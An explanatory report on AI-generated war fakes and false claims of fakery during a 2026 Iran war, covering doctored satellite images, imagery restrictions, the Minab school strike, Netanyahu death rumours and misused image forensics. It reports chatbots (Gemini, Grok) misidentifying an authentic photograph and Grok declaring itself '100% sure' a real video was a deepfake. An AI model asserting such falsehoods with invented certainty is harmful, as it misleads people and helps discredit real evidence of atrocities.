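Many other people posted fakes for attention or money. X shares revenue with some users based on how many impressions their posts get, so a creator with a large following can earn more by posting a fake missile strike than by debunking one. The two networks that ISD studied appeared to be partly motivated by money. Most BRICS4CLICKS accounts changed their usernames during the war, often to resemble news outlets, and nearly two-thirds had bought a blue check since February. The central account in Verified4War, "Times of Iran News", had changed its name 69 times since 2021. Other accounts in that network posted questions such as "do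 you stand with Iran" to attract replies.

A propaganda office could also do all of this. Several Iranian embassies and a Russian diplomat shared BRICS4CLICKS posts, but ISD found no further evidence that a state ran either network and could not tell whether the operators wanted money or influence. Cutting off payment would deter them only if they wanted money.

### X's rule on paid war footage

On 3 March Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced that creators who posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing the AI would lose their share of revenue for 90 days, and permanently after a second offence. According to LatestLY, X would find offenders through Community Notes on their posts or through metadata and other signals that AI tools leave in a file.

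Both methods miss many fakes. Users can strip the metadata from a video before posting it, and Brookings points out that few notes win enough support to appear. A company with its own moderators can reassign them when a war starts, but X cannot order volunteers to write notes or agree with each other. The share of notes that volunteers rated helpful had been falling while the share about AI rose. Volunteers can also wrongly agree that a real strike video is AI, and the person who filmed it could then lose three months of income.

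Most people who post fakes have nothing to lose under X's rule. Dale reported in CNN's *Fake explosions, fake missiles, fake troops* that the overwhelming majority of X users are outside the payment programme. Embassies also don't post for a share of the advertising money. According to The Times of Israel's *X cracks down on AI-generated war footage as Iran misinformation runs rampant*, the rule covers AI-generated videos, so it would not apply to still images such as fake satellite photographs. It also leaves out old footage with false captions, the larger group on Full Fact's list. Creators who disclose their use of AI can keep earning. BRICS4CLICKS got more than 11 million views from a labelled AI video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv.

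For creators who do get paid, the deterrent depends on how often X catches them. Suppose that X catches one undisclosed fake in ten and that a creator normally earns about the same each month. The expected cost of a first offence is then:

0.1 × 3 months' pay = 0.3 months' pay, or about nine days' worth.

A fake is still worth posting if it brings in extra income worth more than nine days' pay. If X caught half of such fakes, that threshold would rise to a month and a half's pay. The threat of permanent exclusion makes a second attempt riskier, especially for someone who has spent years building an account, but much less for someone who can start again under another name.

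Early evidence suggests that the rule did not stop AI war fakes from spreading on X. Chopra, Dubey and Pestre, in *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown*, found AI videos of captured American soldiers, a ruined Israeli city and burning embassies still circulating later in March. Joe Bodnar of ISD said the feeds he monitored were still full of AI war material, according to Ratopati's *AI-Generated Fake Content Surges on X Amid Iran-US Tensions, Despite Platform Policies*. One premium account's fake video of a "nuclear-capable" Iranian attack on Israel drew many more views than Bier's announcement. BRICS4CLICKS also posted unlabelled fakes that drew millions of views during the month ISD studied.

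These researchers could see what stayed online, but not what creators decided against posting. A before-and-after comparison would also be difficult, because the war was only three days old when Bier announced the rule. X removed many of the accounts in the two networks, including "Times of Iran News", but ISD could not tell whether X knew the accounts were working together.

### A "destroyed" radar in the wrong country

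The Tehran Times, the state-linked newspaper that had shared AI footage of a ruined Tel Aviv in 2025, posted two satellite images on X in the first weeks of the 2026 war. It claimed they showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone strike "completely destroyed" it. The post drew more than 950,000 views, and copies in several languages took the total into the millions.

In *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict*, a fact check for DW, de Graaf (2026) traced the "before" picture to Google Earth. It is a real image from 10 February 2025, but it shows a US naval base in Manama, Bahrain. The "after" picture is an altered version of the same image. Buildings change shape between the two, straight lines no longer meet, and the debris repeats in a way that real wreckage would not.

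The most persuasive mistake is a row of parked cars. Researchers noticed that the cars stand in identical positions in the authentic image and the altered one, according to the Taipei Times, which carried an AFP report. Any real picture of the damage would have to date from after the war began, more than a year later. Suppose that the row has 20 spaces and that each is equally likely to be full or empty on any given day. The chance that all 20 match on two dates is:

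0.5²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,050,000.

That calculation ignores the exact angle and position of each car, and including them would make a match even less likely. Vehicles in long-term storage would match far more often, so the cars are the strongest evidence when combined with the distorted buildings.

The same AFP report describes a fake image purporting to show that Israeli or American jets had bombed the painted outline of an aircraft on the ground in Iran while the real planes were safe elsewhere. AFP found Google's SynthID watermark in the image, and the coordinates printed on it were gibberish. Neither AFP's report nor de Graaf's mentions a watermark in the radar picture, so the evidence that it is fake comes from comparing it with Google Earth.

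This forgery was easy to expose because the original image was free and public. But exposing it did not show what had happened to American bases. Iran had in fact attacked the base in Manama, and authentic images from the satellite companies Planet Labs and Airbus showed damage there, so a reader who concluded from the fact check that the base was unharmed would have been wrong. The fact check also did not establish the condition of any radar in Qatar. An analyst would have needed a new image of the correct site to do that.

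Other forgers also added damage to real images. One picture of burning oil fields in Qatar still had Gemini's logo in the corner. An X account posing as MizarVision, a satellite intelligence company in Shanghai, shared a black-and-white view of Qatar's Ras Laffan refinery with several plumes of smoke. The oil tanks matched Google Earth, but the plumes were all at nearly the same stage, as if somebody had copied and pasted one explosion. The real MizarVision publishes only on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat.

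Few people know what a fire or a bomb crater should look like from orbit. Symeon Papadopoulos, who researches media verification at the Greek institute CERTH, told DW that most viewers would miss a small change to a satellite image. Brady Africk, an open-source analyst, said there was "no such link" between how hard a satellite image is to capture and how hard it is to fake, though some people assume there is one. Someone who would recognise a carrier with a crooked deck as fake may therefore accept a grey smudge on a roof as bomb damage.

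### When new satellite images stopped coming

Satellite companies can expose a fake quickly if they have a recent picture and are willing to show it. After militants attacked the airport in Niamey, Niger, images spread that seemed to show the main civilian terminal on fire. Vantor, one of the largest satellite imaging companies, checked its own pictures and confirmed that the viral ones were fake.

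During the Iran war, outsiders increasingly had to do without satellite images. In March, Planet Labs, which operates the largest fleet of Earth observation satellites, extended its delay on high-resolution images from four days to two weeks for all of Iran, the Gulf states and allied military bases. Vantor blocked images of American and allied bases. The Decoder reports that both companies told The Washington Post they were not acting on government orders.

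Suppose somebody posts a fake image of a destroyed radar on the day of the alleged strike. The best rebuttal is an authentic image from that day or later that shows the radar intact. Under the first rule, analysts could get one from Planet after four days, and under the second only after 14. Without it, even skilled analysts could spend ten hours on the fake and still be unable to say whether the radar was standing. Under the second rule, a newsroom would have to return to the question two weeks later, when most readers had moved on.

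The delay hindered checks on real strikes in the same way. Carlos Gonzalez, who heads research at Bellingcat, said in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) that without recent images "our findings require more careful qualification". Analysts could still use older images to work out where a video was filmed. Free images from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites were also available, but each pixel covers ten metres by ten. These images can show that a large building has gone, but not the parked cars that gave away the Tehran Times picture, which would be smaller than a single pixel.

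On 4 April Planet stopped releasing images of the conflict region altogether. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that the company was complying with a US government request, that the block covered images taken since 9 March and that Planet expected it to last until the war ended. Planet would make exceptions case by case for urgent needs or the public interest. It told customers by email that the government had asked all satellite companies to withhold images. But Ynetnews' *Planet Labs halts Iran war imagery indefinitely* reports that other providers had their own controls and had not heard from the government. Vantor continued to describe its limits as company policy.

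The companies and the government had a serious reason for the limits, because the people who fired a missile can use the same picture as a reporter to check whether it hit its target. Members of the US administration and Congress also suspected that Iran was using commercial images to choose targets. The argument for limits is strongest for recent pictures of aircraft and troops, which move, and weaker for a month-old picture of a bombed school.

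The government making the request was also a party to the war. Early satellite images had shown that American strikes damaged civilian sites and that American bases suffered more damage than the Trump administration had admitted. Iran censored its press and shut down the internet. Outsiders therefore had fewer satellite images and less evidence from the ground to check either government's account.

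De Graaf and The Decoder both argue that fabricated images filled the gap. That is plausible, but neither counts fake satellite images before and after the restrictions. The Tehran Times would have had a motive to post its radar picture even without the restrictions. The evidence that the restrictions slowed checking is much stronger than the evidence that they caused more forgeries.

Planet reopened its archive in early July. Кенер (2026), in *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране*, a Russian-language report for the Israeli outlet Channel 7, says the release contained about 250,000 images taken since 9 March and showed damage at nearly 800 military sites in Iran. An image taken on 4 April became generally available about 90 days later. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) notes that researchers could now study what the warring parties had done during the blackout.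 Historians and war crimes investigators can use such images after three months, but by then fact-checkers can usually no longer reach the people who saw the fake.

Restrictions continued after the release. By 11 November, Planet had only partly restored access to Middle East imagery, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). In a New York Times opinion piece that day, the open-source analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs wrote that the restrictions had also covered places such as Gaza and southern Lebanon. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarises the consequences they describe: researchers find it harder to tell what kind of building a strike destroyed and which weapon hit it, and aid groups find it harder to assess what displaced people need.

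Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, doubts that the limits kept the pictures from Iran. He said Chinese and other competitors quickly offered images of the same places. If so, Iran's armed forces could still buy images that many journalists could no longer get. Reporters can also turn to Chinese suppliers, but they would then depend on companies under another government's influence, and they would have to check that they had found the real MizarVision.

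American officials may gain more control over satellite images. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that hold government contracts. The US government is the largest customer of both Planet and Vantor, so the two companies already have reason to comply with its requests, even without a legal order.

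## The Minab cemetery photograph: real evidence dismissed as AI

The fake radar picture led people to believe in destruction that it did not show. Some people who saw an authentic photograph from the southern Iranian city of Minab made the opposite mistake and insisted that it was AI-generated.

### The strike and the graves

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school, which stood beside a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards. Samaneh Moafi of Forensic Architecture, a London research group that reconstructs attacks from pictures and video, described the sequence in Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be “AI”*. Nine strikes landed within about a minute and a half, starting at around 11:20 a.m. The first was 130 metres from the school. The fourth hit the school ten seconds later, and a boy named Mohammad Taha,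 who had run from the playground to his classroom, died there.

Casualty figures differ by source and date. Iranian authorities gave a total of 168 dead, according to Full Fact, but Iranian state media gave 168 as the number of children killed, along with 14 adults, according to Cohen's July CNN story, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In March, OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 civilians dead. In July, Democracy Now! reported that at least 121 schoolchildren and 26 teachers had died, while a letter from U.S. senators (2026) cited reports of about 120 children and at least 175 people in all. Many accounts call the school a girls' school, but boys had classes on the ground floor.

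A few days after the strike, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of the cemetery. The graves lay in rows of 20. Diggers had finished more than 60 and marked out dozens more in chalk. Reuters distributed a picture of the graves, dated 2 March and credited to an Iranian government media department.

Alimardani and Rigot (2026) write in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called the minister's photograph AI-generated. These critics had reason to distrust the source, because the Iranian state has long dismissed evidence of its own violence as a foreign fabrication, and its forces had killed thousands of protesters that winter. But they took this as proof that the photograph was fake, when it was only a reason to check it.

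Chatbots gave other wrong answers about the photograph. Google's Gemini placed it in Turkey in 2023, and Grok, the chatbot built into X, placed it in Jakarta in 2021. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493* lists the errors, citing the Guardian. Turkey had a catastrophic earthquake in 2023 and Jakarta buried many Covid victims in 2021, so the chatbots may have connected the picture with those disasters because they produced similar rows of graves.

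The three explanations contradict each other. A photograph taken in Turkey can't also be from Jakarta, and a real photograph from either place isn't AI-generated. Anyone who asked both chatbots would have known that at least one was wrong. But someone who only wanted a reason to ignore the picture could choose any of the three.

### Matching the cemetery

Researchers used satellite images to match the photograph to a cemetery in Minab, and compared it with video and pictures from other angles. The satellite match ruled out Turkey and Jakarta as the location. It also made complete fabrication very unlikely, because an invented cemetery would hardly have the same layout as a real one.

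Geolocation was far more useful here than it had been for the Evin clip, because workers dug these graves after the strike and a forger had no old photograph of them to start from. To match the new rows, a forger would have needed a real picture of them, which would have made a fake unnecessary.

Somebody could still have used AI to add graves to a real picture. The other angles and the video help to rule this out, because the added graves would be missing from them. A forger would have had to alter all the material consistently, including other people's pictures.

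This kind of check needs a recent, sharp satellite image. Planet Labs was delaying such images in March, and the free Sentinel-2 images might show a patch of disturbed earth but not the individual graves.

The authenticated photograph shows that people in Minab had prepared a large number of graves at once, but not how many children had died. More than 60 finished graves and dozens of chalk outlines are consistent with both 147 deaths, the total for children and teachers in Democracy Now!'s figures, and the 182 that Iranian state media reported. The picture also contains no evidence about whose missile hit the school.

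### Who fired the missile

On 5 March Reuters reported that an initial internal US inquiry had found American forces likely responsible for the strike, as Stewart and Ali recall in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Reporters at The New York Times reached a similar conclusion from public evidence, according to PolitiFact. They compared the time of the strike with official statements about US operations. Satellite images showed that the school building was part of the naval base in 2013 and that a wall separated the two by 2016. An expert told the newspaper that the military had probably misidentified the school as a target.

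On 8 March the Iranian news agency Mehr uploaded a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base. The New York Times (2026) verified the video and also found a US Defense Department code on missile fragments that Iran's state broadcaster had shown near the school. A separate investigation, summarised in Snopes' *Saturday Edition*, concluded that four photographs of fragments were authentic and showed parts of a Tomahawk. Moafi says the United States is the only party to the war that has this missile. President Trump claimed in March that Iran also had Tomahawks but offered no evidence, according to Sky News' *Senators demand Pentagon reveals outcome of Minab school strike probe* (2026).

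The Mehr video shows a missile hitting the base next to the school, not the one that hit the school itself. Moafi places that Tomahawk in a second wave of strikes, after families and rescuers had arrived. The case for American responsibility therefore depends on the combination of the timing, the fragments, the missile next door and the US military's own preliminary finding. By 11 March reporters had learned that, according to the finding, outdated targeting data was to blame. Human Rights Watch responded the next day that using such old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

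Reconstructing the attack in detail took much longer. In early July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) published an account drawn from videos, other open-source material, human rights reports and interviews with people inside and outside Iran. Airwars, a British group that investigates civilian harm, keeps an archived copy of the New York Times report.

Forensic Architecture worked with Sky News, which sent a team to Minab and broadcast a documentary in mid-July. The researchers examined years of satellite images of the building. Signs of military use had disappeared by October 2015. A football pitch appeared by 2017, and by 2018 the walls were blue and pink to mark the boys' and girls' sections. The researchers also used photographs and videos from the school's own website, some taken only weeks before the strike, to build a 3D model of every classroom. They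 found no hidden room that could have had another purpose. A clinic, a supermarket and a car wash stood nearby, and many neighbouring businesses and institutions had active social media accounts.

In May Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, testified that the inquiry was complex because the school was on an active missile base. Forensic Architecture answered this argument with evidence that anyone with recent satellite images could have seen a separate school with its own walls, entrances and playground. The evidence does not show that the neighbouring base was inactive.

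Moafi argues that US forces could have recognised their mistake before the second wave, since Iranian channels were reporting on the school from about 1:45 p.m. But The New York Times found that the base was hit again within around two hours of the first strikes, or by roughly 1:20 p.m. Both times are approximate, and a more exact timeline is needed to establish which came first. If the second wave came before the broadcasts, nobody could have used them to stop it, although the military might have had other warnings.

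### The president's doubt

In July the Fox News reporter Trey Yingst asked Trump about images of fragments that appeared to come from Tomahawks, and whether old intelligence or a mistake could explain the strike. Trump agreed that it could, then added that "it's also possible that those images that you have are AI-generated", according to Democracy Now!'s transcript. He was talking about the fragments, not the cemetery. CNN's story describes the pictures as satellite imagery, which does not fit Yingst's question.

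Trump gave no evidence for the suggestion, and Snopes had authenticated photographs of the fragments four months earlier. Even if every photograph of a fragment were fake, that would not clear the United States. According to Cohen's sources, the military had completed the first two stages of its own damage assessment within a week of the strike, and both pointed to American responsibility.

He had made similar claims in March, when he said that images of 250,000 Iranians at a rally for their new supreme leader were "totally AI generated" and that the event had never happened, according to a Reuters story in Al-Monitor (2026). He also said that Iran's "kamikaze boats" did not exist, though Reuters had verified footage from the Iraqi port of Basra in which explosive-laden Iranian boats appeared to attack two tankers. In the same post he complained about AI depictions of a successful attack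 on the USS Abraham Lincoln, and such fakes did exist. A supporter who knew about them might reasonably, but wrongly, have believed him about the rally and the boats.

Trump may have believed what he said in July. If so, he wasn't lying, but his remark still let him avoid a question about evidence without examining any, as a lie would have. He also told Yingst, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

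An officer from outside Central Command had led the formal investigation and submitted findings in April, but Central Command kept them. By early July the Pentagon had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the usual third stage of a damage assessment, in which analysts review all the satellite images and other intelligence. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage and blamed the delay on failures going back years. Another source said the investigation and the review could have run at the same time.

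In September, Bloomberg reported some of the unreleased findings, citing officials involved in the review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, summarises the reported causes as flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline goes too far, since AI was only one of several causes and the Pentagon had published nothing. By mid-October the findings were still unpublished, and defence officials reportedly planned to hold them until after the November midterm elections. The Pentagon had not confirmed this plan, according to *Gillibrand urges release of Iran school strike report after reported delay* (2026).

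Trump could dismiss the photographs in one sentence, but outside investigators needed months to explain what had happened. They still could not see the targeting records that would show why it happened. Proving the facts was difficult partly because the government that held the best evidence did not release it.

### Fakes that discredit the real thing

People who sympathised with the victims also made the real evidence easier to dismiss by sharing fake images. Zarah Sultana, a British member of parliament, shared an image that supposedly showed Iranian parents leaning over their children's body bags. Full Fact found it was fake. Siwei Lyu, a forensics expert at the University at Buffalo, pointed to identical portraits on several shrouds, smears where other faces should have been, and people in the background whose bodies merged.

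The account behind the earliest copy that Full Fact could find said it had "shared the AI-generated photo symbolically to reflect the scale of the tragedy". The image spread without that explanation to people who took it literally, as happened with the satirical recording of a coup plot in Sudan. A drawing would have conveyed the same grief without looking like evidence.

The image was especially harmful because it showed the same funerals as the cemetery photograph. Suppose someone sees three pictures of the burials and then reads that one is fake. A third of the pictures they know about are now fakes, even if hundreds of authentic ones exist. They may never hear that the other two are real, because fact-checkers rarely publish a headline about an authentic picture unless somebody has already challenged it. Full Fact did at least separate the false image from the event by telling readers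 that the strike had reportedly happened.

In April 2026 Eyal Yakoby, a pro-Israel commentator who supported the war, posted an AI image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran and presented it as evidence of another atrocity, the killing of protesters in January. Full Fact and Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify identified it as fake. Alimardani and Rigot argue that the image helped the Iranian government portray all evidence of the killings as foreign propaganda.

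Real pictures of those killings were much less dramatic. People in Shiraz sent WITNESS photographs that showed only blood on the pavement, because lifting the phone higher might have attracted attention. Guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained people who had protest footage. A forger at a safe distance can show the whole street, but a witness who has to hide the camera will usually produce a picture that is hard to geolocate and easy to overlook.

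In April 2024, unknown people used AI to add a third leg to a photograph of an injured man at Al Shifa Hospital in Gaza, apparently so that the image would be exposed as fake. Others then shared it as proof that images of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. The open-source analyst Tal Hagin found the original photograph, in which the man had two legs, but the altered version kept circulating. Checking for the usual signs of AI does more harm than good against this tactic, because a viewer who recognizes the extra leg as AI-generated may wrongly conclude that there was no injured man.

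Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza, was raising money online when Bluesky users accused him of being an AI creation, citing garbled English on his blanket. He spent hours defending the fact that he existed. Meaningless lettering had been good evidence against SalamPix's street scene, but factories also print and embroider misspelled English on real blankets.

### The interval of doubt

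From cases like these, Alimardani and Rigot conclude that a fake can succeed even when fact-checkers expose it. AI-generated lies, they write, "only have to create an interval of doubt". Meanwhile, people hear that the massacre may have been staged or that the grieving mother may be an actor. By the time investigators check the evidence, many people have formed an opinion and stopped paying attention. A false accusation against a real picture can have the same effect. In Minab the interval lasted at least two weeks, counting from the date on the Reuters picture to 17 March, the date the AI Incident Database gives for the chatbots' errors.

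The argument is most convincing when people have to act before anyone can verify what they are told. In June 2025 many Iranians distrusted Israeli warnings about coming strikes, and fake emergency alerts circulated alongside the official ones. Someone deciding whether to leave an apartment could not wait for a fact-check, because hesitating for even an hour could be fatal.

It is less certain that doubt lasts among the wider public. Alimardani and Rigot describe individual cases and do not measure how many people rejected the cemetery photograph or how many changed their minds after researchers authenticated it. Some people who called it AI might have rejected any evidence from the Iranian government, as many did with other pictures before AI. Despite the accusation, Reuters reported five days after the strike that the US was likely responsible.

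In another respect, their phrase may understate the problem, because an interval ends, but people can easily raise the same doubt again. Snopes authenticated the missile fragments in March, and Trump questioned such pictures in July. Fact-checkers can republish their old findings, but they have to reach a new audience each time.

Critics of the more powerful side also make accusations of fakery. In May 2025 a video spread of Palestinians cheering at a food distribution site in Rafah run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, which had US and Israeli backing. Critics of the foundation called the video AI-generated, but Hany Farid found no sign of that. Alimardani and Rigot consider the footage real but think its message that Palestinians welcomed the foundation is misleading. The critics could have challenged that message with evidence about conditions at the site. Calling the video fake instead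 gave the foundation's supporters an easy reply.

Professional investigators seem to have been less swayed by these doubts than the public. Sam Dubberley said that fakes slow his team at Human Rights Watch but have not changed how it examines possible war crimes. This is compatible with Alimardani and Rigot's argument, because an investigator can reach the right conclusion about a strike after most people have stopped paying attention. In Minab, neither the diaspora accounts nor the chatbots changed the findings about who was responsible.

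Slower work can still leave other crimes unexamined. Suppose that a team can investigate 100 incidents a year and that sorting through fakes and answering false accusations adds a fifth to the time each one takes:

100 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 83 incidents.

The team might get all 83 right, but it would have no time for the other 17, which would probably have fewer deaths, less footage or no journalists nearby. The Minab school got the attention of several international newsrooms and two dozen senators. A family whose house was hit the same week may have only a few pictures on a phone, and nobody with time to show that they are real.

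Alimardani and Rigot therefore want to protect witnesses before the accusations start. They want safer ways to record and send footage, including apps that preserve data about its origin, and copies of archives kept in several places. These measures could shorten an investigation, but they would not have made the Pentagon release its report.

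## Authentic images declared fake by bad analysis

The accounts that called the Minab cemetery photograph AI-generated relied mainly on distrust of the minister who had posted it. Other people have backed the same accusation with what looks like evidence, such as miscounted fingers, a coloured heatmap or a chatbot's reply. In March 2026 people made such accusations against the prime minister of Israel, who spent several days trying to prove he was alive.

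### Netanyahu's fingers

Rumours that Benjamin Netanyahu had died were already spreading when he gave his first press conference of the war on 12 March. He had missed a military cabinet meeting the day before. Reporters joined over Zoom for security reasons, according to TPS's *Netanyahu Takes a Coffee Break to Swipe at Online Death Claims* (2026), and some viewers thought the blue curtains behind him were digital. Then a screenshot spread in which his right hand seemed to have six fingers. Users concluded that the video was AI-generated and that Netanyahu was therefore dead.

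Tuquero checked the full recording for *No, Netanyahu didn’t have six fingers during his press conference* (2026) and found five fingers on each hand. Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show Netanyahu With Six Fingers On His Right Hand* (2026) traces the illusion to a brief shadow by a crease in his palm, 34 seconds into the official video. The screenshot that seemed to show a sixth finger came from a rebroadcast overlaid with several channels' logos. Even a fake address would not have shown that Netanyahu was dead, because living politicians also use AI, as Netanyahu had for a message in Farsi.

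X users who asked Grok about the hand got contradictory answers. One reply called the sixth finger "a classic AI artifact" (Chowdhury, *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, 2026), while another called it an optical illusion (NDTV, 2026).

On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video from a café in the hills near Jerusalem. He joked that he was dying for coffee and held up both hands so viewers could count his fingers. Users now objected that his coffee should have spilled, that his pocket moved strangely and that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024. Some said the clip was a deepfake based on pictures of his 2024 visit to the same café, according to The Jewish Chronicle.

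Grok told one user it was "100% sure" that the café video was a deepfake. In replies quoted by NDTV, it claimed that nobody had reported such an event and that "the original post" described the clip as unreleased AI. But the video was only hours old, and Netanyahu's Hebrew caption read only "They say I'm what? Watch". Grok had probably treated another user's accusation as evidence.

Tuquero's *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (2026) provides better evidence. The beams and shelves matched those in a September 2025 video of the café's interior, and the café posted its own pictures of the visit. Hany Farid's company, GetReal, found no sign of AI in the images or sound. V.S. Subrahmanian and Marco Postiglione of Northwestern University got mixed results when they analysed Netanyahu's videos, but found that the date on the till was in 2026.

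Chowdhury's newsroom, BOOM, also sent the café clip to WITNESS, which passed it to three teams of experts. None found significant evidence of manipulation. Some tools flagged the pixels around the coffee cup, but the experts attributed this to the sharp contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket.

The matching interior proves little by itself, since a forger could start from pictures of the real café, as someone probably did with the gate of Evin prison. The date on the till contradicts the theory about the 2024 visit. The café's photographs are stronger evidence because they came from someone outside the government, although a determined doubter could say the owner was helping with the deception.

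On 16 March Netanyahu posted a video of himself greeting people outdoors. Viewers noticed that a ring seemed to vanish from his finger, probably because compression had blurred it. Chowdhury reports that a Community Note cited the ring and called the footage fake. The next day Netanyahu appeared with Mike Huckabee, the US ambassador, who said that President Trump had asked him to make sure Netanyahu was okay.

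### Why another video could not help

One short video was enough for Zelensky in 2022, but Ukrainians doubted only one message and trusted the channel he used to answer it. People who doubted Netanyahu's video distrusted the channel itself. If they believed Israel's government had faked the first video to hide his death, they would expect it to fake a second. A new clip gave them little reason to change their minds, because it was about as likely to appear if he was dead as if he was alive.

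More footage also gives people more chances to find something odd. Suppose that one frame in 1,000 contains a misleading shadow or blur. A one-minute clip at 30 frames per second has 1,800 frames, so the chance of finding at least one such frame is:

1 − 0.999¹⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 83%.

The chance is over 99% for three such clips. The true figures would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike, but each extra minute of authentic video still makes a false discovery more likely. Tal Hagin, the open-source analyst, told Chowdhury that people whose evidence collapses "just move straight to the next so-called piece of evidence".

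Hagin asks for stronger proof when the accusation is less plausible. Showing that a random TikTok clip is AI-generated requires much less evidence than showing the same about a video on an official government account. Netanyahu needed witnesses his doubters did not associate with him, such as reporters from neutral countries who could meet him in person. Huckabee was a poor choice because his government was fighting on Israel's side.

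Nobody measured how many people believed the rumour. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, but that count may include jokes and corrections. OECD's *Suspected AI-Generated Video of Israeli PM Netanyahu Sparks Misinformation Concerns* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents that researchers might consult, has an AI-written summary that describes the authentic videos as suspected deepfakes.

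### Heatmaps of Niloofar Square

People who accused two sets of photographs from Tehran of being fake used evidence that looked more scientific. After the strike on Niloofar Square on 1 March, an X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist posted coloured overlays of Erfan Kouchari's pictures. The user added answers from Gemini and ChatGPT and called the photos "very likely all AI-generated images".

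A forensic heatmap colours each part of a picture according to how irregular it is by some measure. A car pasted into a street scene, for example, may stand out. Tech Policy Press consulted two experts about the overlays. Nikos Sarris, of the media verification group MeVer, said they did not pick out any meaningful flaws. In his experience, software for detecting AI-generated images usually assesses the whole picture, while local maps are better suited to older kinds of editing. İlke Demir, who runs the start-up Cauth AI, believed the heatmaps were AI-generated. Their legend read "Low / High / Map", which makes no sense as a scale.

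Kouchari posted two images side by side on Instagram, which he labelled as the original and edited versions. A young man, an elderly man and a girl in pyjamas were in the same positions in both, but he had heavily processed the edited version. He wrote that even the raw photos would not convince his accusers. The post had 615 likes when he deleted it.

A second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had already provided stronger evidence by recording the scene seconds later from another position, with different victims in the frame. A forger would have had to invent the same square consistently from both viewpoints. But Vakili also supplied Parspix, so anyone who thought the agency was fabricating pictures could distrust both men. Footage from a passer-by with no link to the agency would have been more independent.

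### Error level analysis of a screenshot

On 9 March Arash Khamooshi photographed a huge crowd in Tehran's Enghelab Square, and The New York Times published the picture. An X account called the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute called it a fabrication. TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation* lists the supposed signs, including uniform noise across the crowd, unusually clean values around a fountain and suspiciously even flags. Eyal Yakoby helped spread the accusation, and a month later he presented an AI image of bloody streets as real.

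The account's main exhibit was an error level analysis, a method that Neal Krawetz presented at a computer security conference in 2007, according to FotoForensics' *Frequently Asked Questions*. It relies on the way JPEG files save space. JPEG software divides a picture into squares of eight by eight pixels and rounds the values that describe each square, which discards fine detail. Error level analysis saves the picture again at a known quality and measures how much each pixel changes:

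error level = | value before resaving − value after resaving |.

A simplified example shows why this can expose an edit. Suppose the software rounds to the nearest ten. A value of 47 becomes 50 on the first save, a change of 3, and stays at 50 on the second, a change of zero. If somebody pastes in a new object with a value of 47 between the two saves, the second save changes the object by 3 but leaves its surroundings unchanged, so the object shows up as a bright patch on a dark background.

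The error-level image of an authentic picture also has bright and dark areas. FotoForensics' *Error Level Analysis* advises users to compare edges only with edges and surfaces with surfaces, because high-contrast edges are normally brighter than plain walls or sky. A dense crowd consists almost entirely of edges, while paving or water around a fountain may be smooth, so a difference in brightness between them is not a sign of forgery.

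The method is also poorly suited to detecting pictures that AI generated from scratch, because it identifies regions with different compression histories, and a fully generated picture may have the same history throughout. Whatever the result, the test could not have shown whether Khamooshi's photograph was real or AI-generated.

The institute had made the more basic mistake of running at least some of its tests on a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the surrounding buttons and text (Silverman and Mantzarlis, 2026, *The Instagram AI influencer grift is evolving*). Platforms commonly shrink and recompress uploaded pictures. A phone or computer then rescales them to fit the screen, and the screenshot records those new pixels. The old eight-by-eight squares no longer line up with the new ones, and freshly drawn text sits beside a picture that has already been compressed several times.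 The analysis then mostly measures what Instagram and the device did, so it cannot show what happened to the photograph before the newspaper published it.

The same account posted a "normal map", a tool 3D artists use to simulate light on a textured surface. On a flat photograph, it just turns changes in brightness into colours. Craig Silverman calls this kind of display "forensic cosplay".

The first post in the thread drew more than 600,000 views. The Times replied that the picture was genuine and that the analysis had used a reposted copy. The institute then deleted its posts that called the picture fake, but screenshots had already spread among Iranians abroad. A proper test would have started with Khamooshi's original file and other pictures of the square from that day.

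### Real photographs with AI in them

Sometimes the accusers are right that AI has changed a picture but wrong that the event never happened. On 2 March 2026, after Kuwait reportedly shot down three American warplanes by mistake, a picture of a US pilot kneeling in front of a local man spread. The pilot seemed to have only four fingers on each hand. AFP's *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of US-Israel war on Iran* (2026) reports that the agency's fact-checkers found Google's SynthID watermark in the picture.

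They kept looking and found a blurry version on Telegram that otherwise matched exactly. Verification tools rated that version as real. A video showed the same scene, and satellite images confirmed the location. Somebody had apparently used AI to sharpen an authentic picture.

Sharpening software cannot recover detail that the camera never recorded. A face only a few pixels wide could belong to many people, so the software fills in a plausible one. It can also get the hands wrong. In one case, somebody used Google's AI on a real picture of a fire near Erbil airport in Iraq, and the new version had much larger flames and a bigger column of smoke.

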